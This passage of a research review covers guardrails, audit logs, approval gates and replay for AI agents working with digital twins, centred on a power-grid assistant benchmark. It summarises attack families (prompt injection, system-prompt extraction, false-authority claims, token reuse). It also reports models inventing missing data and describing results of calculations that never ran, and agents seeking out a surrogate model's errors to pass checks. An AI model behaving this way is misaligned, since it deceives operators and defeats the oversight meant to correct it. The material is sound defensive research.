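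The engineer approves through the dashboard's prompt, not by typing in the chat. A message claiming that the shift supervisor has already agreed has no effect. The log records the token's use and the study's completion as separate events, so an auditor can tell whether an approved study finished.

The token is not tied to the state of the grid. This hardly matters for a study of yesterday evening, but an expiry time alone would be a weak safeguard for switching. *Context Is Not Authority* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for financial agents that checks the current market and account state again just before the software uses an approval. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* describes a system in which each approval covers the exact contents of a file. The software recalculates the file's hash before running it, so nobody can swap the file after the review.

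### How the researchers tested it

The benchmark has 118 tasks. Of these, 62 are ordinary requests for measurements, notifications, network layout or simulations, including 12 that need two tools in sequence. The other 56 test the controls:

- 12 ask for an action that needs approval
- 12 contain invalid inputs
- 10 ask about periods with missing data
- 8 run while a service is failing
- 14 are attacks

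The attacks belong to twelve families. Some target the model's instructions through direct prompt injection, commands hidden in the descriptions of network equipment, or attempts to extract the system prompt. Others claim false authority to get past the approval gate, reuse a spent token, hide content in a valid input field, or press the model to use an unlisted tool. The remaining five corrupt the measurements with non-numeric or implausible values, make a tool unreliable, try to exhaust the step limit, or push the model to invent missing data. Ten of the twelve families contain only one task, so the benchmark covers many kinds of attack but little variation within each.

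The main model, Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters), ran the whole benchmark five times, for 590 runs. In a separate study, Mistral-Nemo and three larger models (gpt-oss 20B, Qwen2.5 32B and Command-R 35B) each ran it three times, for 1,416 runs in total. All four models can run on a single graphics processor, which would let a grid operator keep its data on its own machines.

The evaluation software scored each run by reconstructing it from the audit trail and comparing the reconstruction with the list of calls returned with the answer, rather than relying on the model's account of what it had done. Both records still came from the system under test, so an action that bypassed both would have gone unnoticed. The records did reveal violations when the researchers switched controls off, which is some evidence that poor logging did not cause the clean results.

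### Results of the main campaign and the four-model study

No run broke any of the four rules. The number of runs that tested each rule varies, because most requests don't need approval and some runs don't end in an answer. The table gives the counts and, for each, a lower bound on the true compliance rate.

| Rule | Main campaign | Lower bound | Four models | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only listed tools run | 590 of 590 | 99.49% | 1,416 of 1,416 | 99.79% |
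| Runs stay within the step limit | 590 of 590 | 99.49% | 1,416 of 1,416 | 99.79% |
| No side effect without approval | 590 of 590 | 99.49% | 1,416 of 1,416 | 99.79% |
| Approved calls match their approvals (runs that need approval) | 75 of 75 | 96.08% | 180 of 180 | 98.35% |
| Every number comes from a permitted source (runs that end in an answer) | 331 of 331 | 99.10% | 796 of 796 | 99.62% |

The attacks triggered the rules. In the main campaign, the layer blocked all 15 of the model's requests for an unlisted tool. It also refused the spent token each time and withheld four answers in which the model had typed a number or cited an unknown label.

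Completing the task was harder. The system succeeded in 553 of the 590 runs, or 93.7 per cent. Another five answers were too ambiguous to score automatically, and the 93.7 per cent counts them as failures. Two of the researchers judged these answers without knowing which version of the system had produced them, and accepted four. The 32 clear failures came from the model's choices:

- 11 used a wrong source or input
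- 7 listed the wrong items after a two-step search
- 3 proposed a study of one line when the engineer had asked for two
- 3 announced that data were missing without looking
- 3 were in a format the layer could not parse
- 5 refused the request or went off topic during an attack

In the four-model study, task success ranged from 89.8 to 94.1 per cent. The smallest model did best, probably because the researchers had written the instructions while working with it. Making the main model's output more random lowered its rate of correct tool choices from 96.8 to 91.9 per cent but caused no rule violations. Within this benchmark, then, the layer kept the system to the rules, and the model affected only how useful it was.

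### How much the clean runs prove

A perfect record does not show that violations are impossible. Suppose each run has the same probability p of obeying a rule, independently of the others. The probability that n runs in a row all obey it is pⁿ. If p is low, a long clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The smallest value that survives satisfies pⁿ = 0.05, so:

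p = 0.05^(1/n)

For the 1,416 runs, the 1,416th root of 0.05 is about 0.9979, so the results are compatible with any compliance rate above about 99.79 per cent. A system that broke a rule once in 470 runs on average could still have produced these results by luck. At 1,000 requests a day, such a system would break a rule about twice a day.

The calculation also wrongly assumes that the runs are independent. They repeat the same 118 tasks, which the researchers generated from templates with only 87 different wordings. If each task counted once, the lower bound would fall to 97.5 per cent overall and to 82 per cent for the 15 tasks that need approval. These figures are too low, since the four models did not all respond in the same way, but they show how much the headline figure depends on repetition. Mylonas and colleagues say that their bounds describe this benchmark and not live operation.

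Repeating a request is especially weak evidence about fixed code, because the code handles it the same way every time. If the layer has a bug, it will probably appear with an input nobody has tried. An operator would learn more about the layer from a hundred new kinds of request than from another thousand runs of the old ones.

### The same model without the layer

The researchers also ran the benchmark three times with the main model and the same tools but no enforcement layer. All 45 runs that needed approval went ahead without it. Eight runs exceeded the step limit. Of the 273 runs that ended in an answer, only 107 (39.2 per cent) gave numbers that the retrieved data supported.

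The set-up almost guaranteed the first result, because removing the gate left nothing to make the software wait. The result confirms that no other part of the system was holding those calls back.

The 39.2 per cent figure should also be read with caution, because the comparison measures the loss of several aids together. Without the layer, the model received raw data of up to 12,000 characters per result, had no labels to cite, and got no notice when data were missing. In 30 of the 166 unsupported answers, the model invented values for periods with no data.

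Without the layer, the model chose the right tool for 95.2 per cent of ordinary requests, compared with 96.8 per cent with it. The share of requests it completed correctly fell from 92.5 per cent with the layer to 47.3 per cent without it, mostly because of unsupported numbers. An institution that tested only tool choice would have seen little difference between the two systems.

Another comparison kept the layer but replaced the language model with a simple program that matches words in the request to a tool. It broke no rules and completed 77.4 per cent of ordinary requests. It failed all 12 two-step tasks because it selects only one tool. It completed 48 of the 50 single-step requests, or 96 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for the language model in the main campaign. The test requests were written from templates, which favours a program with a fixed vocabulary, and engineers in a control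 room would phrase things in more ways. Even so, an operator who mainly needs single lookups should check whether a language model is worth the extra errors and delay.

### Switching off one control at a time

To find out what each control contributes, the researchers disabled them separately and ran the tasks most likely to expose the gap.

| Disabled control | Result | With the control on |
|---|---|---|
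| Input schema | 18 of 36 invalid requests reached execution | None did |
| Whitelist | All 9 requests for unlisted tools got past the layer | None did |
| Approval gate | All 45 calls that needed approval ran without it | None did |
| Step limit | 33 of 78 runs took more than five steps, and one made 14 calls | None did |
| Summary and output check together | 9 of 132 answers contained unsupported numbers | None did |

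The nine unlisted tools did not exist, so requests for them would fail with or without the whitelist. To check whether the whitelist itself blocked requests, the researchers added a harmless hidden tool, which ran only when the whitelist was off.

Disabling one execution control did not weaken the others, but they did not make up for its absence, because each checks something different. The whitelist cannot catch a bad date, and the schema does not check whether anyone has approved the call. The two controls on numbers overlap more. When the researchers removed only the summaries, the model broke the citation rule in 60 of 132 answers, and the output check caught all 60. The engineer still received only supported numbers, but more of the replacement answers did not give her what she had asked for.

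These protections add little delay. With one user, the layer's checks took an average of 12 milliseconds. The total response time was about 2.1 seconds, nearly all of it the model's processing time. With eight simultaneous users, the checks took 16 milliseconds, while the typical response time rose to 6.9 seconds because requests queued for the model.

The timings exclude the person's decision at the approval gate, which could take far longer than everything else. The researchers also counted 5 to 8 interactions to get a result from the ordinary dashboard, compared with one typed request to the assistant. They counted actions, not time, and an engineer who checks the assistant's source line has to do some extra reading.

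### Correct provenance and wrong answers

In the main campaign, all 331 answers that the researchers checked for provenance passed. When they checked whether answers contained the facts the engineer had asked for, 297 of 315 did, or 94.3 per cent. Of the 18 that failed, 7 listed the wrong items after a two-step search. The other 11 used a wrong source or input:

| Mistake | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
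| Wrong data series | 5 | Tomorrow's forecast of generation instead of demand; solar power instead of wind |
| Wrong day | 2 | The period started on a neighbouring day |
| Wrong hour | 3 | The simulation used a neighbouring hour |
| Wrong number of items | 1 | The engineer asked for the three latest notifications and got the default number |

Every figure in these 11 answers had a true and complete record of where it came from. If an engineer asks for tomorrow's wind forecast and receives the solar forecast, the value, unit, time and source can all be accurate. An auditor who only checks the displayed number against the database will find nothing wrong. To find the error, the auditor has to compare the engineer's question with the tool's inputs, both of which are in the log.

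The check also does not catch errors caused by the twin's approximations. The twin divides the measured national load equally among its load points, so the layer can faithfully report a simulated line loading even if the real line carried much more.

The software can't trigger an action because of any of these mistakes, and each one is visible in the answer, so Mylonas and colleagues argue that the remaining risk is limited. But the engineer can act on a wrong forecast herself, for example by scheduling too little reserve power, and that decision never passes through the assistant's approval gate. A visible label also helps only if she reads it. The errors affected about 3.5 per cent of ordinary requests, which is rare enough that a busy engineer might stop checking.

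The researchers plan to give the layer a fixed list of easily confused data series, so that it asks the engineer which one she means. This could prevent the five errors of that kind, but not the other six, which involved wrong days, hours and counts.

### Approval without an operator

No engineer took part in the tests. When a task needed approval, the evaluation software approved the proposal in the operator's place. As in the robot simulation by Qin and colleagues, the tests therefore evaluated the gate and not human judgement.

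In three runs, the request was for a study of two lines failing, but the model proposed a study of only one. The evaluation software approved all three proposals, and the runs passed the test of approval compliance because the gate had handled the proposals correctly. They failed a separate test of whether the action matched the request, which the other 57 of the 60 proposals passed. Losing two lines is usually harder on a grid than losing one, so an engineer who missed the difference could conclude that the network would cope with a double failure that nobody had studied.

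A careful engineer might have noticed the missing line on the approval prompt. The evaluation software detected the problem only because the benchmark listed the correct inputs for each task, and a real control room has no such list. The researchers plan a simulation with operators that will compare the assistant with the ordinary dashboard and measure, among other things, whether people catch answers from the wrong source.

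### Trust in the layer itself

In their tests, the researchers assumed that an attacker could manipulate the engineer's requests, the measurements and the availability of services, but not the enforcement layer. They did not test against someone who could edit the whitelist or the code that issues tokens. They have not formally verified the enforcement layer, and they built the system, the benchmark and the scoring software themselves. The code and the tasks are published, so another operator can repeat the tests on its own network.

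The audit trail also depends on this trust. The system stores it permanently in a database, but the paper describes no append-only log, hash chain or signatures. This corresponds to level 0 on the scale of Nian and colleagues.

*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found failures in other approval software: 4 of 59 publicly shared workflows carried out an action after a person had rejected it, and one agent framework failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions. An institution should therefore test refusals as well as approvals, and check the result in the system where the action takes effect.

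### Comparable prototypes in science and health

The Greek prototype belongs to the better-studied kind of operational agent. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviewed agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. It found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, as the prototype does, and much less for agents that change configurations.

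*APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States that comes closer to physical action. It is an assistant for a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays for experiments, and it can move the motors that position equipment as well as analyse data. Before each move, fixed code checks the target position, the limit switches, the distance, the speed and the duration. The researchers gave four models 50 dangerous requests each, using a simulated motor controller. None of the 200 trials produced an unsafe command with the checks in place, but 15 did when the same rules were written only into the model's instructions.

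The zero again follows largely from the design, since the code refuses whatever its rules forbid. The 15 failures are more informative, because they show that models told about the limits still broke them in 7.5 per cent of trials. Mylonas and colleagues removed their layer altogether, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of enforcing rules in code from the effect of having rules at all.

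Tripathi and colleagues also found models describing results, including tables and file sizes, from calculations that had never run. Their software now blocks any result unless a tool ran. They caution that this check does not guarantee that the result is right, because a fitting procedure can report success while returning roughly the value it started with.

In health care, *FastOMOP* (Moeller-Grell, Shenzhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that turn questions about patient records into database queries. A rule-based layer blocked all 20 hostile requests, and the system rejected all 20 questions unrelated to the data. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the formula above gives a lower bound of only 86 per cent, and the researchers acknowledge that 20 handmade attacks are too few to establish robustness. On legitimate questions, the system answered correctly 84 per cent of the time on records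 from a US hospital, 87 per cent on records from the UK's National Health Service and 94 per cent on synthetic data. Accuracy fell to 40 per cent for questions that combined three or more medical concepts, so most answers to such questions were wrong even though the safety rules had allowed the queries and the system had logged them in full.

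## Why a simulator makes recording, replay and override harder

An auditor who doubts an answer about patient records can rerun the logged query on the same records. A line-failure study run on a digital twin of a power grid is harder to repeat, because its result depends on the twin's state, forecasts and solver settings at the time, and the twin has since taken in new measurements. Overrides are also harder, because an engineer who steps in changes the real grid, while the twin may keep simulating from the grid's earlier state.

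### What a replay needs

In *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) describe what a tester must hold constant and store so that others can repeat a test of an agent. They illustrate their proposed method with constructed cases but have not yet tried it in an institution. For a physics model, they would store the hash of the model file, the solver, its step size and tolerance, the starting state, the parameters, and how variables and units map onto the rest of the system. An agent's own log may contain none of these, because the agent only sends a request and receives numbers.

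A replay record for the line-failure request might look like this. All the values are invented.

| Item | Sample entry | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 3 March, 17:40:12; the engineer's name and exact words | To compare the question with the tool's inputs |
| Language model | Exact version; instructions, version 12; temperature 0; full output | The provider may change the model without changing its name |
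| Tool call | Failure of line 14 at 18:00 on 4 March, as proposed and as executed | To detect any change between the two |
| Approval | The engineer's name, 17:40:31, and the text of the prompt | To establish what the engineer agreed to |
| Twin software | Version 4.2.1, with the versions of its libraries | A later correction to the code may change the result |
| Starting state | Snapshot 8821 and its hash; switch positions as of 17:35 | Switch positions determine where power can flow |
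| Input data | Demand forecast issued at 16:00; wind forecast issued at 12:00; all values | The supplier may overwrite old forecasts |
| Random seed | 48213, used to generate 200 wind scenarios | Another seed gives different scenarios |
| Solver | Method, tolerance of 10⁻⁶, limit of 20 iterations, starting voltages | Other settings may give no solution or a different one |
| Clocks | Real time of the run, simulated hour, time of the latest measurement | To establish how old the information was |
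| Result | All 200 scenarios solved; highest loading 97.3 per cent, on line 17; raw output | To compare with the replay |

Software generates a sequence of apparently random values from a number called a random seed, so the same seed reproduces the same sequence. A study of a single forecast would not need a seed.

The operator has to keep the files that the record refers to for as long as it keeps the record. Snapshots can be large, so the operator might save a full one each night and only the changes during the day.

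How closely investigators can repeat an episode also depends on what the agent acted on. According to Wang and colleagues, exact replay is possible in a pure software environment, conditional with a digital twin or physics model, weak when the simulator is connected to real equipment, and impossible in the field. After an event on the real grid, investigators can reconstruct the grid's state in a simulator and run it forward, but this tests their model of the event rather than repeating the event.

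### Why the model may answer differently

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. At a temperature above zero, the software chooses among them partly at random. At zero, it always takes the most probable one, but two runs can still differ.

One cause is rounding. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model adds up a great many such numbers, in an order that can depend on the hardware, the software version and how many other requests the server is handling. The difference is usually harmless, but if two words are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that word.

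An institution that runs a model on its own machines can remove most of this variation by fixing the hardware, software and settings, but customers of a hosted model may not have that control. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted to run every model at temperature zero in *SimVerity*, a study of smart-home agents, but had to leave out GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI's interface rejected any temperature other than the default.

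The best remedy is to store the model's output and replay only what happened next. Wang and colleagues define replay as starting from the saved state, applying the recorded events in order, and checking that the final state has the same hash as the original, without requiring the model to generate the same text again. For the line-failure request, the auditor would feed the stored tool call into the enforcement layer and the twin. A match would show that the number the engineer saw follows from the recorded state and inputs.

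Rerunning the model can still help the operator estimate how often it makes a certain mistake. If it chooses line 41 instead of line 14 in three of a hundred attempts, the operator knows the mistake could recur. But only the stored output can show which line the model chose in the original run.

Even the twin may not give exactly the same numbers after the operator moves it to new computers. The hashes would then differ, so the auditor also needs the values themselves and a tolerance agreed in advance. If x is the original result, x′ the replayed one and ε the tolerance, the two agree when:

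|x′ − x| ≤ ε

Suppose the tolerance ε is 0.1 percentage points. A replayed loading of 97.32 per cent supports an original of 97.30. A replay of 100.03 also agrees with an original of 99.98, but the line's limit lies between them, so the auditor cannot tell from the replay whether a warning was justified. Agreement within the tolerance is therefore enough only when both results fall on the same side of every limit that matters to the decision. Line numbers, recipients and approvals must match exactly. If the study used random scenarios and nobody stored the seed, the auditor can at best compare overall results, such as the share of scenarios with an overload.

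### When a simulated action needs approval

Mylonas and colleagues require approval for any tool that can change the system's state, trigger notifications or start an external process. Their prototype requires approval before a line-failure study, even though running a study on a twin does not open a real switch. Its other simulation tool runs without approval.

If a strict rule makes an engineer approve dozens of harmless studies, the engineer may give less attention to the request that matters. Strict rules can also block valid actions, as *From IT Security to Reality Risk* (Addington, 2026) illustrates with a toy simulation of a warehouse and three suppliers. A digital twin proposes orders, and software scores each order's potential impact to decide whether people must be involved. Blocked valid actions made up 1.8 per cent of all proposals with the highest thresholds for human involvement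 and 9.7 per cent with the lowest, though the exact percentages depend on the invented warehouse.

It would be reasonable to require approval for a simulation only if it does at least one of the following:

- changes a shared twin that other staff or systems rely on
- takes computing capacity away from urgent studies
- sends its result to someone outside the control room
- triggers or authorises an action on the real grid

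Other studies could run on a private copy of the twin without approval, with a full record. If a study later leads to a proposal to open a switch, the engineer approves that proposal and sees the study behind it.

The software must also identify whether it is connected to a copy or to the real system. The command "open switch 14" can be identical in both cases, and tests of AI agents have reached live systems by mistake. Wang and colleagues propose that each connected system declare in advance whether it can be observed, changed, copied or reset. A run would not start if a capability it needs were missing, and nobody could replace a connection during the run without creating a new version and recording the change. An auditor could then tell which system received each command.

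### Changes between proposal and execution

Some simulators change an agent's plan as well as test it. *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an online artificial society in which language-model agents study, work, produce goods and trade. Before an agent acts, a component called the Action Simulator predicts the agent's energy, money and stock after each step of its plan, and repairs the plan where a step would fail. A repair might insert a meal, reduce a trade or add the purchase of a missing material.

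The researchers compared the lists before and after this check in 10,149 planning episodes, using four tasks.

| Task | Episodes in which the list changed | Length of the approved list relative to the proposal (median) | Agent's proposed actions kept | Approved actions completed before a correction or new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-technology production | 97.1% | 3.13 | 75.8% | 47.0% |
| Building wealth and education | 98.1% | 2.46 | 70.7% | 65.8% |
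| Trying varied actions | 90.6% | 1.59 | 77.7% | 73.7% |
| Making computer chips efficiently | 100.0% | 5.56 | 40.3% | 36.6% |

In the chip task, a proposal of ten actions would typically become a list of about 56, only about four of them from the agent. These figures are rough because they combine averages from different episodes, but they show how little of the agent's plan an auditor might see in the executed actions.

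Fan and colleagues conclude that the simulator largely preserved the agents' intentions. Between 79.8 and 95.2 per cent of the substantive types of action, such as production or trade, survived the check. This measure is generous, because a trade counts as preserved even if the quantity sold changes from fifty units to five. It also ignores order, so the same actions in a different sequence would count as unchanged. In power grid switching, a change of order could turn a safe transfer into a power cut.

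Such repairs help in a game and may help in an institution, but they can hide a badly behaved agent. Suppose a bank's agent proposes a transfer of £50,000 and the simulator cuts it to the permitted £10,000. A log of executed payments would show only a payment within the limit, even if the agent had asked for five times its limit every day this month. Separate entries for the proposal and the command would reveal this, and the log should also name the rule behind each change.

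In AIvilization, a user can tell an agent to buy something or go to sleep, and the simulator also checks and repairs these commands. If an engineer orders a 20-megawatt reduction and the software makes it 12, the action that runs is not the override she chose. The software should show her the changed command before carrying it out, or at least tell her immediately afterwards.

### Simulated time and real time

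At 17:40 the engineer asks the twin about 18:00 tomorrow, and it takes two seconds to answer using measurements from 17:35. If the log had only one timestamp per event, a reader could confuse these times. Wang and colleagues give each event a sequence number and allow separate entries for the time in the scenario, the simulator's internal clock and real time. If a measurement from 17:38 arrives at 17:43, the software adds it as a new event instead of inserting it into the earlier history. An auditor can then see that the twin did not have the measurement when it ran the study.

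Simulators can also run much faster than real time. In the four AIvilization tasks, time ran 35 times faster than in the ordinary game. If a person took five minutes to approve an action at that speed, almost three hours would pass in the simulation. Pausing the simulation during the decision would give the person unlimited time. Neither approach would show whether the person could intervene soon enough in a real control room. A program can approve actions in the person's place, as in the tests of the Greek prototype, but the results then leave out human delay. Wang and colleagues would require researchers to disclose this substitution and its effect on timing.

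A plan can also pass a check and become unworkable before the agent carries it out. In AIvilization, prices and supplies may change in the meantime because other agents keep trading. In the chip task, only 36.6 per cent of approved actions ran before the software had to correct the list or make a new plan. Fan and colleagues consider some such failures unavoidable when the shared world keeps changing. A second check immediately before execution reduces the risk, as it does for approvals that can become outdated.

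### Fast models and the errors they bring

A detailed physics model may take too long to check an action before its deadline. Engineers can instead use a surrogate, a simpler model that approximates the detailed one and runs in seconds. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) works through an invented example set in an office building.

At 13:20 an agent for the electricity network requests that the building use 120 kilowatts less between 14:00 and 16:00. The building has one minute to commit. Its operating agent proposes to let the rooms warm up by reducing cooling, but a fixed rule prohibits any occupied room from exceeding 28°C. A surrogate model predicts each zone's temperature by treating the zone as a simple network of heat stores and resistances. Its declared margin is ±1°C at 95 per cent confidence, and the software adds the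 full 1°C to the prediction before comparing it with the limit.

| | First proposal | Revised proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the chilled-water temperature | 3°C higher | 2°C higher, after extra cooling from 13:30 |
| Reduction in demand | 150 kW | 120 kW |
| Predicted room temperature | 27.5°C | 26.9°C |
| Prediction plus margin | 28.5°C | 27.9°C |
| Decision | Refused | Accepted |

The software refuses the first proposal four seconds after receiving it and schedules the revised one 28 seconds later, within the deadline. If ŷ is the prediction, m the margin and L the limit, the rule is to allow the action only when:

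ŷ + m ≤ L

The software's decision depends on the margin as much as on the prediction. It will block safe actions if the margin is too wide and permit harmful ones if it is too narrow. With a margin of 1.2°C instead of 1°C, the pessimistic figure for the revised proposal would be 28.1°C, and the software would refuse that proposal too. Ghoroghi says that the 1°C is illustrative and that real margins over several hours are often larger.

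Agents can make this worse by seeking out the surrogate's mistakes. In the example, the building earns more for a larger reduction, so its agent has a reason to keep trying plans until the software accepts one. The accepted plan may be the one whose temperature the surrogate most underestimates. A margin calculated from ordinary operation could therefore be too small for plans an agent has chosen because they pass the check.

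Ghoroghi proposes recalculating the margin every week from the surrogate's past errors and recording those errors, the model version and the calibration dates. The log also contains both proposals, the refusal and the temperatures that followed. An operator could add a slower check by running the detailed model afterwards on a sample of accepted and refused plans. The sample has to include refused plans because real measurements can reveal that an action was wrongly permitted, but not what would have happened if a blocked action had gone ahead.

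For less urgent limits, it may be best not to block actions at all. In Ghoroghi's example, the software blocks actions that could overheat occupants or damage equipment, but enforces the building's carbon budget later, through metering and penalties. One afternoon's emissions are small, and the forecast of the grid's carbon intensity is less certain than the temperature forecast.

### Whether success in simulation carries over

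A perfectly recorded simulation can still give the wrong answer about the real world. Zhan and colleagues measured how often this happened when an agent passed a test in simulation and the same test then ran in a real home. They call a pass in the simulator followed by a failure in reality a false clearance:

False clearance risk = P(real test fails | simulated test passes)

Researchers ran matched commands in a simulator called SimuHome and on smart lights in a home. They used a camera as an independent check, but only after testing that it could reliably distinguish on from off in the current daylight. If the camera failed that test, they recorded no verdict instead of counting the trial as agreement. The simulator passed all 240 light trials in the main calibration, but the results on the real lights depended on what the researchers asked and when.

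| Question | False clearances in 240 trials |
|---|---|
| Had the state changed when the software returned the command as complete? | 240 |
| Did the software report the right state at the specified moment? | 20 |
| Did the camera see the right state at that moment? | 42 |
| Was the light in the right state after it had settled? | 0 |

All 42 failures on camera occurred within a fraction of a second of a command to switch a light off, so a check after the light had settled would have missed them all. The delay hardly matters for a lamp, but an agent that treats a command as complete before it has taken effect may start the next step too early. On a grid, opening a second switch before the first step is complete could leave customers without power.

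Zhan and colleagues then tested whether past failures could predict new ones. They estimated the risk for each type of condition, such as switching off along a particular control path, as (k + ½)/(n + 1), where k is the number of failures in n trials. Five failures in five trials give an estimate of about 92 per cent, while none in thirty gives 1.6 per cent. They froze these estimates before testing them on a new arrangement, in which a door sensor switched a lamp. The initial passes in this test came from the home's real control software running with virtual devices, not from SimuHome.

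The researchers' method gave more accurate estimates than a simpler forecast in all eleven sessions, which included 132 trials. The simpler forecast used only the control path and the moment of the check, ignoring the type of test or command. But a table of past delays for each device and command did better than the researchers' method in seven of the last eight sessions, when curtains kept the lighting steady. All eleven sessions took place in one home, and six of the last eight gave identical outcomes, so the results are weak evidence about other buildings. They do suggest that an institution can learn a lot by recording how long its own equipment takes to respond.

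A second simulator added no independent check, because two simulators that leave out the same delay will agree however large the delay is. On 160 of the earlier light trials, its results matched SimuHome's wherever both produced one. Its clock moved in steps of a tenth of a second, which was too coarse to test the shortest delay. In the remaining 120 trials, it passed 21 that the camera had recorded as failures.

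How real software reports a device's state also made a difference. The researchers repeated parts of the test in an office and a second home, for a total of 200 trials, and found no false clearances in completion, reported state or settled state. Checks on changes within a fraction of a second produced no verdict because the cameras at these sites could not measure them. The relays there changed their reported state only after the device had confirmed the command. An institution could apply the same principle to its logs by marking each state as confirmed by the equipment or assumed from the command.

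The study also measured auditability, which it defined more narrowly than Nian and colleagues did, as the share of simulated runs in which the agent did what the test scenario specified. It used this measure because only those runs could be paired with a physical trial. The agent program Hermes reached 100 per cent with the model gpt-oss 20B. Two agent programs that the researchers built reached only 52 to 88 per cent with the same model. One of these two reached 100 per cent with Grok 4.5, which ran on its provider's servers.

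Neither the model's name nor the agent program's name was therefore enough to predict whether an auditor could use the runs. The switch to Grok replaced the model, the provider and the serving software together, so the study cannot show which change mattered. An institution that changes any of these parts should repeat its tests and identify the whole configuration in its log.

### After an override

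Suppose the assistant has planned three switching steps and the engineer stops it after the first, then operates a different switch by hand. If the twin still models the assistant's plan as in progress, its next study starts from switch positions that do not match the real grid. Restoring the twin to an earlier snapshot does not help, because it does not move the real switches.

The method of Wang and colleagues offers part of a remedy. Each proposed action names the version of the state on which the agent based it. If that version is out of date, the software holds the action, observes the system again and makes a fresh decision. For the grid assistant, resynchronisation after an override could go as follows:

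1. The software cancels the assistant's pending commands and unused approvals.
2. It records the engineer's action, the real time and the twin's state just before she intervened.
3. The twin reads the switch positions and power flows from the field equipment.
4. It recalculates the flows and compares them with the measurements. If the difference is too large, the assistant stays switched off.
5. The software gives the corrected state a new version number, and the assistant has to make any new proposal from that version.

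The third step can fail if the equipment's reported state is out of date. Zhan and colleagues turned on a television by a route outside the control software, much as an engineer might operate a switch by hand. The software went on reporting the old state in every trial, for at least about 160 seconds in the two trials they could time properly. A successful command through the software corrected the reported state, but on a grid nobody should operate a switch merely to find out its position. In another test, a door sensor's log contained 85 changes of state after only 20 physical cycles, so a twin that counted events could also go wrong. Independent measurements, such as the current on the line, are a better check.

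Addington proposes a continuous measure of how far a twin has drifted from reality:

D(t) = ‖S(t+1) − Ŝ(t+1)‖

S is the state that occurs, Ŝ is the state the twin predicted, and the double bars denote the size of the difference. If this gap passes a set threshold, people investigate and the software can trigger a safety stop. Addington also proposes tracking how long the organisation takes to recover from such a gap. After an override, however, a large gap may only mean that the twin has no data on the engineer's action. The software needs to include that action in the prediction before using the gap to judge the model. Otherwise, a correct intervention could look like a fault in the twin, or trigger a stop when the engineer most needs the twin.

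### When a twin changes what it models

A twin that guides decisions changes the events it predicts. Suppose it predicts that a line will reach 104 per cent of its limit. The engineer moves some generation elsewhere, and the line reaches 91 per cent. The prediction appears to be wrong by 13 percentage points, although it may have been correct and useful.

Burr and colleagues call this influence performative power. They argue that even a passive tool, such as a traffic navigation system, can shape the patterns it describes. An application that sends thousands of drivers down a quiet road makes that road busy. The effect is harder to trace when the twin and the real system are more closely connected. Beyond loose and tight coupling, they describe a third degree, constitutive coupling, in which the two are so interdependent that neither makes sense without the other. Interventions then continually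 reshape both the model and its target.

Burr and colleagues warn that digital twins can become locked in, with their measurements helping to create the reality they are meant to measure. In an invented example, a twin decides which power lines to inspect. Inspectors find faults on the lines it rates as risky because they look there, and the next version of the twin learns from those findings. Faults on other lines remain undiscovered, so the data seem to confirm the ratings. The argument is conceptual, and Burr and colleagues do not measure the strength of the effect in working twins. The mechanism is still plausible wherever a model's advice determines which data it later receives.

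For the overloaded line, an auditor can rerun the study with the engineer's actual changes. If the twin then predicts 92 per cent, its prediction is only one percentage point from the measured value. This supports the model but cannot prove that the line would have reached 104 per cent without her. The record therefore needs the original prediction, the action it prompted and a second prediction that includes the action. The operator could also choose some lines to inspect at random, so that part of its evidence does not depend on the twin's ratings.

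Updates to the twin need the same care. If software automatically retrains the twin on days that were calmer because of its own warnings, the twin may learn that dangerous conditions are safe. Addington would consider an update only after the drift passes a threshold, and would treat each one as a separate event that needs human approval. The model would adapt more slowly, but auditors could match each decision to a definite version, and reviewers could remove misleading data.

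### Separating diagnosis from control

An institution can also limit the language model's role in the loop. In *Separating Diagnosis from Control*, Zhong, Su and Witbrock (2026) let a model assess the situation but use fixed formulas to decide how to respond. They tested this in a simulated care home with 30 residents over 200 days, aiming to reduce loneliness.

Every seven days, the model assesses the loneliest residents and gives a priority score for home visits and another for social events. The software averages the scores. If the average for visits is above 0.75, it raises the probability that a visit helps an eligible resident by 0.05, up to a maximum of 0.5. It also lowers the loneliness score at which residents qualify for visits by 0.02, down to a minimum of 0.4. For example, an average of 0.80 would raise a probability of 0.40 to 0.45 and lower a qualifying score of 0.52 to 0.50.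 An auditor can repeat this calculation by hand from the stored scores without running the language model again.

The researchers compared the design with one in which the model set the values directly. Final loneliness averaged 0.607 with the formulas and 0.687 with direct control, a reported improvement of 11.7 per cent. A policy that never changed scored 0.674. Zhong and colleagues attribute the formulas' advantage partly to the limit on each change, since the formulas changed the values gradually, while the values moved up and down under direct control.

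Some or all of the improvement may instead have come from providing more support. The formulas can only make support more generous, and in every run they moved both visit settings to their most generous limits. The measure of success did not penalize visits, and the researchers did not test a fixed policy that started at those limits. They also used only one small language model and four test runs per design, and had no data from a real care home.

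As in Sprung's proposal for banking, the benefit for auditing comes from the fixed rule and does not depend on the 11.7 per cent. A grid operator could likewise have a model classify a disturbance and fixed code choose from a short list of approved responses, each with a maximum size. Replay would then be exact from the classification onwards, but the classification would still need evidence.

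## Experiments on whether people catch and correct errors

The tests of the grid assistant and the robot gate used software in place of the human approver, so they could not show whether a person would notice a mistake. In experiments with people, experts doing their own jobs often disagree with a machine, but this does not reliably improve the result. People who know little about the subject mostly go along with the machine.

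### Hits, misses and false alarms

A reviewer can err by letting a wrong action through or by stopping a sound one. Psychologists count these errors separately when they use signal detection theory to study how people tell a signal from background noise. The first error is a miss, and the second is a false alarm. Stopping a wrong action is a hit.

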